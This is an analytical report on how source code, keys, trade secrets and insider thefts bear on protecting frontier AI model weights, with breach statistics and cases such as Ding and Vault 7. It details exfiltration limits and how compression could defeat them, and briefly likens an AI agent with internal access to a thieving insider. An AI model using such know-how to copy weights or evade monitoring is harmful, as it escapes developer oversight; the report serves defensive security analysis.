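# How high-value digital assets have been stolen, and what the record implies for frontier AI model weights

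## What is being stolen and how a theft unfolds

Digital theft means copying information without any right to it. The owner normally keeps the original, so nothing visibly goes missing. For decades the most valuable targets were source code, cryptographic keys and trade secrets. The weights of frontier AI models are now among them. Frontier models are those at or near the highest capability available at the time, and weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model outside its developer's control.

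Public cases of weight theft are rare. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND counted one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. One or two cases are little evidence of how the next theft will happen, so any estimate has to draw on the longer record of the other three assets. How reliable that estimate is depends on how similar those assets are to model weights.

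### Four kinds of asset

Source code is the text that programmers write and computers turn into working software. A cryptographic key is a secret number; a computer that holds it can decrypt messages, sign software so that other machines trust it, or move money out of a digital wallet. A trade secret, in law, is information that has economic value because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Code and weights can both qualify. Other trade secrets are know-how: formulas, designs, manufacturing processes and, in an AI company, the methods that make training work.

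| | Source code | Cryptographic key | Trade secret (know-how) | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Megabytes to gigabytes | 32 bytes for a common modern key | From one sentence to a large archive | Hundreds of gigabytes to several terabytes |
| Number of copies | Many, often one on each developer's machine | One or a few, ideally inside tamper-resistant hardware | Scattered over documents, messages and memories | One for each group of servers that runs the model, plus backups |
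| People who need access | Much of the engineering staff | Very few; software uses the key on their behalf | Everyone who does the work in question | Few need the file itself; many need to use the model |
| Can the owner revoke or replace it? | No, though the owner can repair exposed flaws and change any passwords left in the code | Usually yes, but too late for whatever the thief has already opened | No; a court can only award damages or forbid use | No; the stolen copy goes on working |
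| What a thief needs in order to use it | The skill to read it or build from it | The system, data or account that the key opens | Expertise and equipment | Enough AI chips, and the model's architecture |

Of the assets in the table, only keys can be revoked after a theft. The owner of a stolen key can declare it invalid and issue another, and the thief then can't open anything new with the old one. A developer can withdraw a model from its own service, but a stolen copy of the weights will still run on the thief's machines, without the filters and monitoring the developer had put around the model.

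Weights are also unusually easy for a thief to use. RAND names two prerequisites, the computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of layers and connections that the weights fit into. In 2024 it put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word), against reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The half-cent figure somewhat understates a thief's costs, since it assumes that the hardware is already in place. A model that fills hundreds of gigabytes needs a cluster of specialised chips, which a state or a large company can get far more easily than a lone hacker. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, and thinks a thief might infer it from the weights anyway.

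*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a stolen training recipe is useful only to an organisation with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. Such an organisation can then apply the recipe to successive generations of models, whereas a weight file provides a single finished model immediately. Some of the most valuable ideas are so small that an employee can give one away in a casual conversation, with no computer involved.

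A single poorly protected copy of a model's weights can expose them, however well the other copies are protected. The owner has some control over how many copies exist and how many people can reach them, but experts disagree about how far to reduce these numbers. Some of the 32 experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to something like "the low tens". Others thought a cut of that size unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Selling access to a model tends to increase the number of copies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in its February 2026 risk report that its strongest commercial model was available through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as its own service, which probably means there are copies in more than one company's data centres.

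### Four stages

A theft of any of these assets has four stages, though a thief may pass through some of them almost instantly.

The first stage is entry. An outsider gains unauthorised access, for example when an employee types a password into a fake login page or when the intruder exploits a flaw in an internet-facing server. For an insider (an employee, contractor or other person who misuses access the organisation gave them), entry is the moment the misuse begins. At this point an outsider often has access to little of value, perhaps one laptop or email account.

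To reach the asset, the intruder next looks for further credentials (anything that proves identity to a computer, such as a password, key, access token or session cookie). The intruder uses these to take over more powerful accounts and move from machine to machine. An insider whose job involves the asset can skip this stage.

Collecting means reading the asset and putting it into a form that can be moved. This is trivial for a key, but it may be the longest part of the operation for know-how spread over years of documents and messages. Exfiltration, the last stage, is moving the data out of the victim's systems over a network, on a portable drive or on paper.

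Anthropic used a similar division in its May 2025 report on the protections around its model Claude Opus 4. It considered six kinds of attack. Four are initial compromises of employees' devices, suppliers, physical premises or cloud-hosted systems. The fifth is gaining wider access from a limited account, and the sixth is exfiltration.

A route is the way an attacker first gains the access that leads to the theft. Breach datasets record much the same thing as the "initial access vector". A route covers only entry, so two thefts that began with the same fake login page may have nothing else in common. A barrier at a later stage can work against several routes. For example, Anthropic requires a second person to approve any employee's request for access to model weights, which obstructs both an intruder with a stolen password and a dishonest employee acting alone.

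RAND's list of 38 "attack vectors" includes any technique that brings an attacker closer to the weights, at any stage, whereas a route is only the first step of a theft. A real campaign typically chains several techniques together, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe. Each theft has one first step, at least in principle, so shares by route can add up to 100 percent, but shares by technique would add up to more because one theft can involve several.

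### Who and how

Lists of threats often put "state actors" next to "phishing", the use of deceptive messages to obtain credentials or access, which mixes who attacks with how they attack. If state intelligence services carried out six of ten thefts and criminals the other four, and each group used phishing half the time and software flaws the other half, a combined list would show six thefts by state actors, five by phishing and five by software flaws. That makes sixteen entries for ten thefts, because each state theft is counted twice. State actors would top the list, but their rank would not help a defender choose between protecting against phishing and fixing software flaws.

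Insiders are hard to classify because the word describes a person but also implies a method. In this report, the insider route means the misuse of access that the organisation granted. Whether the person is acting for themselves, a competitor or a foreign government is a separate fact about the theft.

To describe the attacker, RAND uses five tiers, OC1 to OC5 ("operational capacity"). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions, each of which sets a rough ceiling on what goes into one operation:

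- OC1, amateur attempts: one person with some professional knowledge of security spends several days and up to $1,000.
- OC2, professional opportunistic efforts: one broadly capable professional spends several weeks and up to $10,000, using infrastructure they already have.
- OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats: ten experienced professionals spend several months and up to $1 million, or an insider with far fewer resources starts from access to sensitive systems.
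- OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions: a hundred people with skills ranging from hacking to recruiting informants spend a year and up to $10 million, with a state's infrastructure and legal cover behind them.
- OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states: a thousand people, some with expertise years ahead of anything public, spend years and up to $1 billion.

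The top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. RAND pairs each tier with a security level of the same number, SL1 to SL5, meant to stop attackers in that tier. The tiers are cumulative, so an OC5 attacker can use every method available to an OC1 attacker and may well prefer a simple one. Unlike the other tiers, OC3 groups a disgruntled researcher with a criminal gang, because RAND judges that defending against either takes a comparable investment. That makes sense for a security budget, but anyone counting the routes to a theft has to separate the two.

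### Size, time and detection

Transfer time is the size of the data in bits divided by the link's speed in bits per second. A 32-byte key is 256 bits. A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at 2 bytes each, is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, announced in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, is a current model of known size. Moonshot publishes the weights, so anyone can measure the file. The cloud provider Hyperstack measured it at 1.56 terabytes.

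| What moves | Size | At 100 megabits per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic key | 32 bytes | Under 3 microseconds | Under 30 nanoseconds |
| 50,000 lines of code, at 40 characters a line | 2 megabytes | 0.16 seconds | Under 2 milliseconds |
| One trillion parameters at 2 bytes each | 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 27 minutes |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 terabytes | 35 hours | 21 minutes |

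A key is too small for traffic-volume monitoring to detect as it leaves, so the defender has to catch the thief earlier, on the way to the key, or later, when someone uses it. The same monitoring can detect a weight transfer that produces forty-four hours of steady outward traffic. A thief who gets half of a document archive can still use those documents, but half of a weight file is close to useless, so a defender who notices the transfer on the second day can still stop the theft in time.

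Anthropic has tried to build on this by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. When it announced the limits in May 2025, it called them preliminary. It expected them to become low enough over time that even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before anyone noticed. The February 2026 risk report says only that the limits make large-scale exfiltration slower and easier to detect.

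If a low cap leaves a thief 1 megabit per second, copying 2 terabytes takes 185 days. If the defender also has a fixed chance *p* of noticing the theft on any given day, the chance that the thief goes unnoticed for *T* days is (1 − *p*)^*T*. With a 2 percent daily chance of detection, the thief has about a 2 percent chance of finishing the 185-day copy unnoticed.

Compression weakens the argument because it shrinks *T*. Two bytes per parameter is no longer standard, even for ordinary use. According to NVIDIA, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work with four-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onward, which is why its file is smaller than that of the trillion-parameter model in the table, even though Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many parameters. The loss in quality can be slight. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that moving from eight bits to four cut the memory needed to run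 the model from 646 to 370 gigabytes and kept 99.0 percent of its average score on eleven tests.

A thief can compress a model more than a company would, because a stolen model does not have to run well straight away. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that a thief can compress a model by a factor of 16 to 100 if they retrain it a little afterwards, and that this could cut a transfer from months to days. In the example above, compression by a factor of 16 cuts the transfer from 185 days to 12 and raises the chance of finishing unnoticed from 2 percent to 79 percent.

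The upper end of that range may be too high. The factor of 16 comes from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, more than a thousand times smaller than Kimi K3. The evidence for factors above 100 on larger models comes from measuring error in the compressed weights, not from testing the restored model. The savings also overlap with any compression already applied, so a factor of 16 measured against 16-bit weights is only a factor of 4 for a model that already uses four-bit weights. Even so, a defender who sets a cap based on the file's size on disk is probably setting it too high.

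A faster link does the same damage with no loss of quality. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy all 2 terabytes in under half an hour, quite possibly before anyone has finished investigating the first alarm. The cap also has to cover every way out. Copying the file to another customer's storage within the same cloud may never touch the link the company monitors, and Anthropic lists a separate control against that. A thief could also carry 2 terabytes out on a portable drive.

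The experts whom RAND consulted argued heatedly about output limits. Some called them an extremely useful tool that barely affects legitimate customers, while others thought them ineffective and impossible to impose without severely harming the service. The disagreement may partly reflect differences in what companies sell. A service that returns text can run on little bandwidth, but one that streams video needs a lot, and a thief can hide far more stolen data in that traffic.

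## What breach statistics measure and what they leave out

Security teams often get their figures on how break-ins start from two annual reports, one by Verizon, the American telecoms company, and one by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, using cases from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, law enforcement agencies and insurers. Verizon counts a case as a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party, which excludes intrusions where the victim is unsure whether this happened. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* covers only the firm's own investigations of targeted attacks during 2025. Because one firm handled every case, the classification should be more consistent, but the cases come mostly from organisations that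 asked Mandiant to investigate.

*M-Trends 2026*, a summary of Mandiant's findings, reports that 32 percent of intrusions began with the exploitation of a software flaw (Kutscher, 2026), close to the 31 percent in Verizon's data. Mandiant is not on Verizon's list of contributors, so shared case files probably don't explain the match.

| First step of the intrusion | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
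| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing | 16% | 6% (email only) |
| Deception in a live exchange | 6% ("pretexting") | 11% (voice phishing) |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | At most 10% |
| Access that another intruder had already gained | No separate figure | 10% ("prior compromise") |

Verizon separates phishing, in which the attacker sends a message and waits for the victim to act on it, from pretexting, in which the attacker plays a role while talking or writing to the victim in real time. Mandiant sorts these attacks by channel, email or voice. Mandiant ranks prior compromise third at 10 percent, so stolen credentials, which rank lower, account for at most 10 percent.

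Which route is most common depends on how finely the categories are divided. Phishing, pretexting and stolen credentials together account for 35 percent of Verizon's cases, more than software flaws. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that flaws overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the 19-year history of Verizon's report. Credential abuse fell from 22 percent to 13, partly because Verizon added pretexting to the chart this year and some cases involve both. Without that change, credential abuse would have been 16 percent, still below software flaws.

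Credentials matter more once an intruder is inside. Verizon found credential abuse at some point in 39 percent of breaches, three times the share in which it was the entry point. A company that set its defenses by the entry figure alone would underrate credential controls, which are most often the barrier between a compromised laptop and the intruder's target.

The category "prior compromise" covers cases where one group breaks in, perhaps with a malicious advertisement, and passes the access to another. It doesn't show how the first group got in. Kutscher puts the median time between break-in and handover at 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. Prior compromise was the most common entry point in ransomware cases, at 30 percent.

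### Why these shares are not base rates for weight theft

A base rate is how often something happened in a comparable set of past cases. Using Verizon's 31 percent as a base rate for model weight theft assumes that a thief who wants one company's most valuable file breaks in by the same methods as an average intruder.

Verizon's entry-point chart also leaves out insiders, because the roughly 20,000 breaches it covers exclude those caused by mistakes or by the misuse of granted access. Elsewhere in the report, Verizon records 766 breaches as privilege misuse. Adding them back would give insiders a share of about 3.7 percent, still behind pretexting. Where Verizon knew the motive for the misuse, it was convenience in 60 percent of cases, such as an employee emailing company data to a personal account to work from home. Money was the motive in 33 percent, and espionage was the motive in 4 percent,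 or at most about thirty breaches. The exclusion therefore matters less than it first appears to. Insiders who are never caught are a bigger problem, because they are missing from the data however breaches are categorized.

Ransomware, in which criminals lock up or steal data and demand payment, was involved in 48 percent of the breaches in Verizon's data. Ransomware gangs can pick whichever victims are easiest to break into. About 96 percent of the ransomware victims whose size Verizon knew were small or medium-sized businesses, which it defines as having fewer than 1,000 employees. A thief who wants a particular model has to find a weakness at the company that holds it. If that company patches its public servers within hours, statistics drawn largely from firms that left theirs unpatched are a poor guide to how the thief will get in.

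The cases are also not independent of one another. In 2025 a gang used a flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite, a widely used package of business software, to compromise more than 100 organisations. Verizon counts victims, so one gang's choice of method can add a hundred entries under software flaws. Verizon also expanded its bulk collection of data from large extortion and espionage campaigns for the 2026 edition, which may explain some of the rise in exploited flaws from 20 percent to 31 percent in a year. Verizon's margin of error for breaches, at most 0.9 percentage points, covers only random sampling variation.

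Some of the victims may not be real. Ransomware gangs publish lists of organisations they say they have robbed, and they may exaggerate to build their reputations. Verizon matched these lists to cryptocurrency payments and found that the typical gang had been paid by only about 9 percent of the victims it named, compared with 31 percent of victims in a separate set of cases. Verizon suspects that gangs recycle old breaches and invent new ones, though the 9 percent figure may also be low because some victims pay quickly enough to stay off the lists.

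The stolen data is also usually of a different kind. Internal material such as emails, plans and reports appears in 67 percent of the breaches in Verizon's data, while highly sensitive information, which Verizon calls "secrets", appears in 13 percent. Thieves may reach secrets by a different mix of routes, but a pooled figure would mostly reflect the other 87 percent of breaches.

Mandiant's cases are probably a closer match to the theft of model weights. They are targeted attacks, and high technology was the most frequently targeted industry in 2025, at 17 percent of investigations. But the sample mixes extortion with espionage, and the breakdown by entry point does not separate the two.

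### How much the choice of sector matters

One remedy is to look only at companies that resemble an AI developer. The past cases chosen as comparable are called the reference class, and Verizon's sector figures show how much the results depend on this choice.

| Sector | Breaches | Internal actors | Espionage motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional services | 2,558 | 3% | 5% |
| Information | 1,099 | 11% | 16% |
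| Manufacturing | 2,713 | 5% | 15% |
| Public administration | 2,410 | 44% | 33% |
| Utilities | 597 | 3% | 71% |
| All sectors | 22,625 | 12% | 13% |

The industry classification Verizon uses puts software publishers in the information sector and research laboratories in the professional services sector. An AI developer could reasonably go in either, and the share of internal actors is nearly four times as high in one as in the other. Neither share is a rate of insider theft, because "internal" also includes people who made honest mistakes.

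The label can be misleading. In public administration, much of the 44 percent reflects mistakes and mishandling rather than spying or theft. Errors make up 31 percent of the sector's breaches, and 88 percent of those errors involve sending something to the wrong recipient. Most of the deliberate misuse is mishandling, such as sending data through an unauthorised channel. Governments also have to report more kinds of incident, and in more detail, than most companies do, which explains part of the gap between the public sector and professional services.

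The 71 percent for utilities is based on fewer than 600 breaches, and counts only those whose motive Verizon knew. One large campaign or one specialised contributor could change it substantially. Still, it is a useful counterexample to the idea that nearly all cybercrime is about money. Secrets were among the stolen data in 68 percent of utility breaches, about five times the overall rate.

Espionage is the motive in 36 percent of breaches in Asia and the Pacific but only 3 percent in North America, home to several of the leading AI developers. Verizon says that the Asian figure partly reflects who contributes data there. The low North American share may result from the large number of extortion cases, which would reduce espionage's percentage even if the number of espionage breaches stayed the same. It probably does not mean that foreign intelligence services have little interest in American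 companies.

Software flaws are the most common entry point in all six sectors for which Verizon gives a detailed breakdown, though their share ranges from 20 percent in healthcare to 42 percent in retail. Their high rank is therefore more believable than any particular percentage. These breakdowns leave out insiders, so they provide no evidence about how common insider breaches are.

### Cryptocurrency: visible losses, obscure routes

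Cryptocurrency theft offers a partial check because it is hard to hide. A blockchain is a public ledger of transfers, so when a thief uses a stolen key to empty an exchange's wallet, anyone can see the transfer. The owner also has a reason to look, since the coins are gone.

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency transfers, counted more than $3.4 billion in thefts from January to early December 2025, Asia Times reported. One theft from the exchange Bybit in February accounted for $1.5 billion of that. Even with a public ledger, totals depend on what each firm includes. Global Ledger, a rival tracing firm, put the year's losses at $4.04 billion across 255 hacks in its *2025 Laundering Race Report* (2026).

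Counting cryptocurrency thefts gives almost the opposite picture from adding up their value. Chainalysis found 158,000 thefts from personal wallets in 2025, worth $713 million in all, according to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. Those thefts made up about 21 percent of the value stolen that year but nearly all of the incidents. Even if exchanges and other services had suffered a thousand attacks, personal wallets would still account for more than 99 percent of the count. Big services lost far more money in far fewer thefts. Three hacks accounted for more than two thirds of the funds stolen that year, Fortune (2025) reported.

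The first half of 2026 looked similar. Global Ledger counted 224 incidents, and three of them (Kelp DAO, Trezor Value Wallet and Drift Protocol) made up 63.9 percent of the losses. May had the most incidents of any month, 56, but only $93 million in losses, compared with $636 million in April.

Figures by value are more relevant to someone protecting a single very valuable asset, but they are also much less stable. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, 1/Σ*w*², where *w* is each case's share of the total. Bybit was about 44 percent of Chainalysis's 2025 total, so the effective sample size can't exceed 1/0.44², or about five. A breakdown of that year's losses by method is therefore about as reliable as one based on five equal thefts, no matter how many small thefts it includes.

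Another weakness of the breakdowns by method is that the ledger shows that a valid key authorised a transfer, but not how the thief came to control the key. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* attributes 88 percent of the amounts stolen in the first quarter of 2025 to compromised private keys. ForkLog, summarising the same Chainalysis research, gives 88 percent as the share stolen from centralised platforms, whatever the method. On either reading, the Bybit theft probably accounts for most of it.

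"Private key compromise" describes an outcome rather than its cause. Global Ledger uses the term to cover stolen logins, leaked access keys for software, exposed recovery phrases and failures of internal security. The same entry in the table could result from an employee who was deceived, dishonest or careless.

The analytics site DefiLlama has a longer and slightly more specific record, covering 518 incidents and more than $17 billion over a decade. *Crypto Hacks Reach $17B, Private Key Breaches Lead Losses* (Hisokawa, 2026) attributes 22.3 percent of the total to brute-force attacks on private keys, 18.2 percent to keys compromised by unknown methods and 10 percent to phishing against wallets that need several people's signatures. The article applies these percentages to incidents, but its headline refers to losses, so they could be shares of either. A properly random 32-byte key has 2²⁵⁶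 possible values, far too many to guess, so either software generated the brute-forced keys with too little randomness or the label is wrong. The 18.2 percent may be the most informative figure, because nearly a fifth of the total had no known explanation beyond the loss of a key, even though the thefts themselves were publicly visible.

It is often clearer who stole an asset than how they did it. Chainalysis attributes 76 percent of the value stolen from cryptocurrency services in 2025 to North Korea, according to the news site Yellow. North Korean operatives have both deceived staff and taken jobs inside the companies they rob, so knowing that North Korea was responsible for a theft does not establish how its operatives gained access.

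### Thefts that never reach the record

A dataset counts a theft under a given route only if someone noticed the theft, the case reached whoever compiles the data, and investigators could establish the entry point. If the chance of meeting all three conditions were the same for every route, each route's share would still be right. Suppose instead that insiders carried out 100 thefts and outsiders exploiting flaws carried out another 100, but the dataset recorded 20 of the insider thefts and 60 of the others. Theft through flaws would then appear three times as common as theft by insiders.

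Detection is probably the most uneven of the three. An extortionist has to tell the victim about the theft to be paid, while a spy does better if the victim never finds out. The median dwell time, the time between an intrusion and its detection, was 14 days across Mandiant's 2025 cases but 122 days for both espionage and North Korean workers hired under false identities. These medians include only intrusions that somebody eventually found. In 48 percent of investigations, the victim first heard of the problem from outside, but outsiders may not notice anything if a thief copies a file and tells no one.

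Insiders are hard to detect because their access looks normal. Verizon recommends reviewing the recent activity of people with sensitive access when they leave, and says this check has uncovered numerous breaches in its data. The number of known insider thefts therefore depends partly on how many employers do such reviews.

Many victims who notice a theft don't disclose it. Breach-notification laws mostly protect personal data, so a company that loses only source code or designs may have no duty to tell anyone, and it has reason to worry about how customers and investors would react. Verizon acknowledges that many breaches go unreported and that classified ones are less likely to enter its data. Both gaps affect espionage data most, and a foreign state's theft of frontier model weights could easily be missing for either reason, or both.

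Evidence of how an intruder got in can disappear before an investigation begins. Many organisations keep their logs for 90 days. The median dwell time in the espionage intrusions Mandiant investigated was 122 days, so more than half would have gone undetected for longer than such logs are kept. Kutscher describes the espionage malware BRICKSTORM staying in place for nearly 400 days. Excluding cases like these from the sample is harmless only if their entry points resemble the known ones, and there is little reason to think they do when the evidence is missing because the intruders were patient and skilled.

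Verizon says it leaves unknown values out of its samples, but it is unclear how far the entry-point chart follows that rule. The chart's sample is 20,023 breaches, almost exactly the 20,021 that remain after subtracting the patterns for errors, misuse and lost or stolen devices from the full total. This suggests that Verizon dropped few, if any, breaches for having an unknown entry point. The four published shares add up to only 66 percent. Some of the other 34 percent is presumably other known methods, since Verizon shows only selected categories. But it also includes breaches whose first step nobody established, unless contributors knew that step in almost every case, which seems unlikely with so much data collected in bulk.

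An estimate of insiders' share of thefts is likely to be too high if it is based on court records, and too low if it is based on Verizon's misuse figures. A prosecution or trade-secret lawsuit generally needs a defendant, and an employer can usually name a former employee, produce the contract they signed and show which files their account downloaded. An intruder working from another country may be impossible to identify or to arrest. Trials also produce unusually detailed public evidence, so the best-documented thefts are disproportionately those in which the owner knew the thief.

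## Theft by employees, contractors and planted staff

An insider does not need to break in, because the employer has already issued a laptop, a password and permission to open the files. The thief only has to collect the material and remove it without looking different from colleagues who open the same files every day. Much the same applies to an outside researcher who receives a model's weights under licence, or to an AI agent that a company lets into its internal systems.

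Patching servers and checking logins do little to stop someone who has authorized access. A company can limit what each person can access, monitor for unusual copying, block ways of moving data out, and scrutinize people more closely when they join and when they leave. Which of these measures helps most depends on the kind of insider.

### Departing, recruited, planted and ideological insiders

A departing employee takes material to a new job or a new company. The intention may form only weeks before the resignation, too late for screening at hiring to detect it. A recruited or bribed employee copies material for someone who pays or pressures them, and may keep doing so for years. A planted applicant already intends to exploit the job when applying for it. An ideological leaker wants the public to see the material, so the owner eventually learns of the theft.

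*From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, sorts Chinese cases slightly differently. It separates employees who leave with information from those who stay and keep passing it on, and adds a third group, people who give other intruders access but may never copy a file themselves.

The same person can steal from one company as a departing employee and from the next as a planted one. Xiaorong You, a chemist, worked on coatings for food packaging at Coca-Cola until August 2017. That month she signed a statement that she had kept no confidential information, and photographed trade secrets on a computer screen to get around the company's security. In September she took a job at Eastman Chemical, partly to steal from it, and she uploaded its files to her Google Drive when she learned that it planned to fire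 her. A jury convicted her in 2021.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, keeps a public list of Chinese espionage cases against the United States. CSIS says recruitment usually involves sex or money. Noshir Gowadia, an engineer on the list, received at least $110,000 for helping to design a stealthy exhaust for a Chinese cruise missile. Prosecutors charged Dongfan Chung, a former Boeing engineer, in 2008 and alleged that he had been acting on Chinese orders since at least 1979.

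Companies also recruit insiders. In 2011 the Chinese wind-turbine maker Sinovel obtained source code from its American supplier AMSC by hiring away an AMSC engineer in Austria with a contract worth about $1.7 million. After a jury convicted Sinovel in 2018, US prosecutors said AMSC had lost more than $1 billion in market value and cut almost 700 jobs. CSIS lists the theft in one line that names both companies but doesn't mention the engineer, so readers of the list can't tell that an insider was involved.

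Bribery also works on junior staff. The American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had paid support staff outside the United States to copy customer records, so that they could later deceive those customers. The support staff could not move the coins themselves, but the records they sold could help a thief steal them.

### Linwei Ding and Google's AI data centres

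Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as an engineer on the software that runs its AI data centres. His job also gave him access to confidential documents about the hardware, including the most sensitive ones. Google restricted those to people whose work required them, logged file transfers and compared badge records with login locations, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025).

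On 21 May 2022 he began copying text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his company laptop. He converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. A Google security manager testified that the cutting and pasting had removed the information that identified Google as the author (Eslinger, 2026, *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*). A filter that searched outgoing files for company markings would presumably have let the PDFs through.

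By 2 May 2023 Ding had uploaded more than 1,000 files. Meanwhile, Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, had offered him the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, and he had spent nearly five months in China, where he met investors on its behalf. By the end of May he had also founded a company of his own, Zhisuan, and was running it. He did not tell Google about either company.

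Google first caught Ding in early December 2023, over an upload separate from his much earlier theft. He told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. On 8 December he signed an affidavit stating that he had deleted everything. He then downloaded the files from the earlier theft to his own computer, less than two weeks before he resigned, according to trial evidence summarised in the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* (2026). He resigned on 26 December, having already booked a one-way ticket to Beijing.

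Three days later someone tipped off Google's security staff that Ding had been pitching investors in Beijing, The Wire China reported. Google searched his full network history only after the tip, and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, 587 days after the first one. Security camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when he was in China.

Google's logs had contained the evidence all along, but its reviews missed it. In hindsight, the easiest chance to catch Ding was on 8 December, when investigators already had a reason to look at his account and could have searched further back than one upload. His signed assurance gave Google no protection, though it may have helped prosecutors later.

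In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts, seven of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts for lack of such proof and upheld the theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as writing that the evidence suggested at most that Ding had formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". A list that classed the case as state espionage after the verdict would have had to reclassify it in August, although nothing about how the files left Google had changed.

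Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. For comparison, a California engineer who stole missile-detection technology was sentenced to 46 months, according to the Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October 2026 that Ding is appealing. That month the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him, according to Hess (2026), in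 *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

How much Google lost is unclear. Ding told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate its AI supercomputers (Bloomberg Law, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*). An expert witness told the jury that nobody could reproduce the system from the stolen documents, though some would help a competitor (Miller, 2026, *Google supercomputing tech couldn't be copied using stolen docs, US jury hears*). Both claims could be true, because Ding was partly selling his own experience.

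Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). It still went unnoticed for nineteen months at a company with a large security staff, so a more careful insider might have done considerably better.

Ding's method of pasting material into a notes program would not work for model weights, because the files are too large. The trial evidence ran to more than 2,000 pages, or about 6 megabytes of plain text at 3,000 characters a page. A two-terabyte weight file is more than 300,000 times larger. The method would work very well for training recipes, which can be only a few pages long.

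### Vault 7: theft from a closed network

Joshua Schulte stole data closer in size to a weight file. He was a programmer in the CIA unit that builds hacking tools, and the unit kept its work on a network cut off from the internet. In March 2017 the publisher WikiLeaks began releasing documents about these tools under the name Vault 7. That October, a CIA task force concluded that an employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes in the spring of 2016. Senator Ron Wyden released a redacted copy of its findings in 2020.

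Schulte had fallen out with a colleague and then with his managers, who took away some of his administrator rights. Prosecutors said that in April 2016 he restored a server to an earlier saved state in which he still had those rights. He copied the backup files, returned the server to its previous condition and deleted logs of what he had done. He no longer had permission to access the files he stole, but his years as an administrator had given him another way to reach them, and changing his listed permissions did not remove it.

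The task force blamed lax security inside the network. Users shared administrator passwords, most of the sensitive tools were not walled off from one another, and nothing effective stopped people from using removable drives. The system also did not monitor user activity. The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it, almost a year later. The task force wrote that the agency might still not have known if a foreign state had taken the data and kept quiet.

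A jury convicted Schulte in July 2022, after an earlier trial had ended without a verdict on the main charges. In February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years, which also covered convictions for child abuse images. Prosecutors argued that he acted out of spite towards the agency, although he is usually grouped with ideological leakers because he gave the material to WikiLeaks. The CIA knew about his grievance with a manager, which may be easier for an employer to notice than political beliefs.

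Disconnecting a network reduces the risk of theft by outsiders but not by insiders, so the insiders' share of the risk rises. Suppose outsiders have a 9 percent chance of stealing an asset in a given year and insiders have a 1 percent chance. Insiders then account for a tenth of the expected thefts. If disconnecting the network cuts the outsiders' chance to 0.5 percent, insiders account for two thirds. The total risk has fallen from about 10 percent to 1.5 percent, so the disconnection was well worth doing, but the next improvement has to come from controls on staff, which the CIA unit had neglected.

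### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

Elon Musk's xAI, a frontier AI developer, has sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li. Much of what is publicly known about the case comes from xAI. Its *Complaint* (2025), filed in August, alleges that on 25 July Li copied confidential material from his work laptop to storage he controlled. He had just received the last of about $7 million from selling company stock. He resigned three days after the alleged copying, having already accepted a job at OpenAI.

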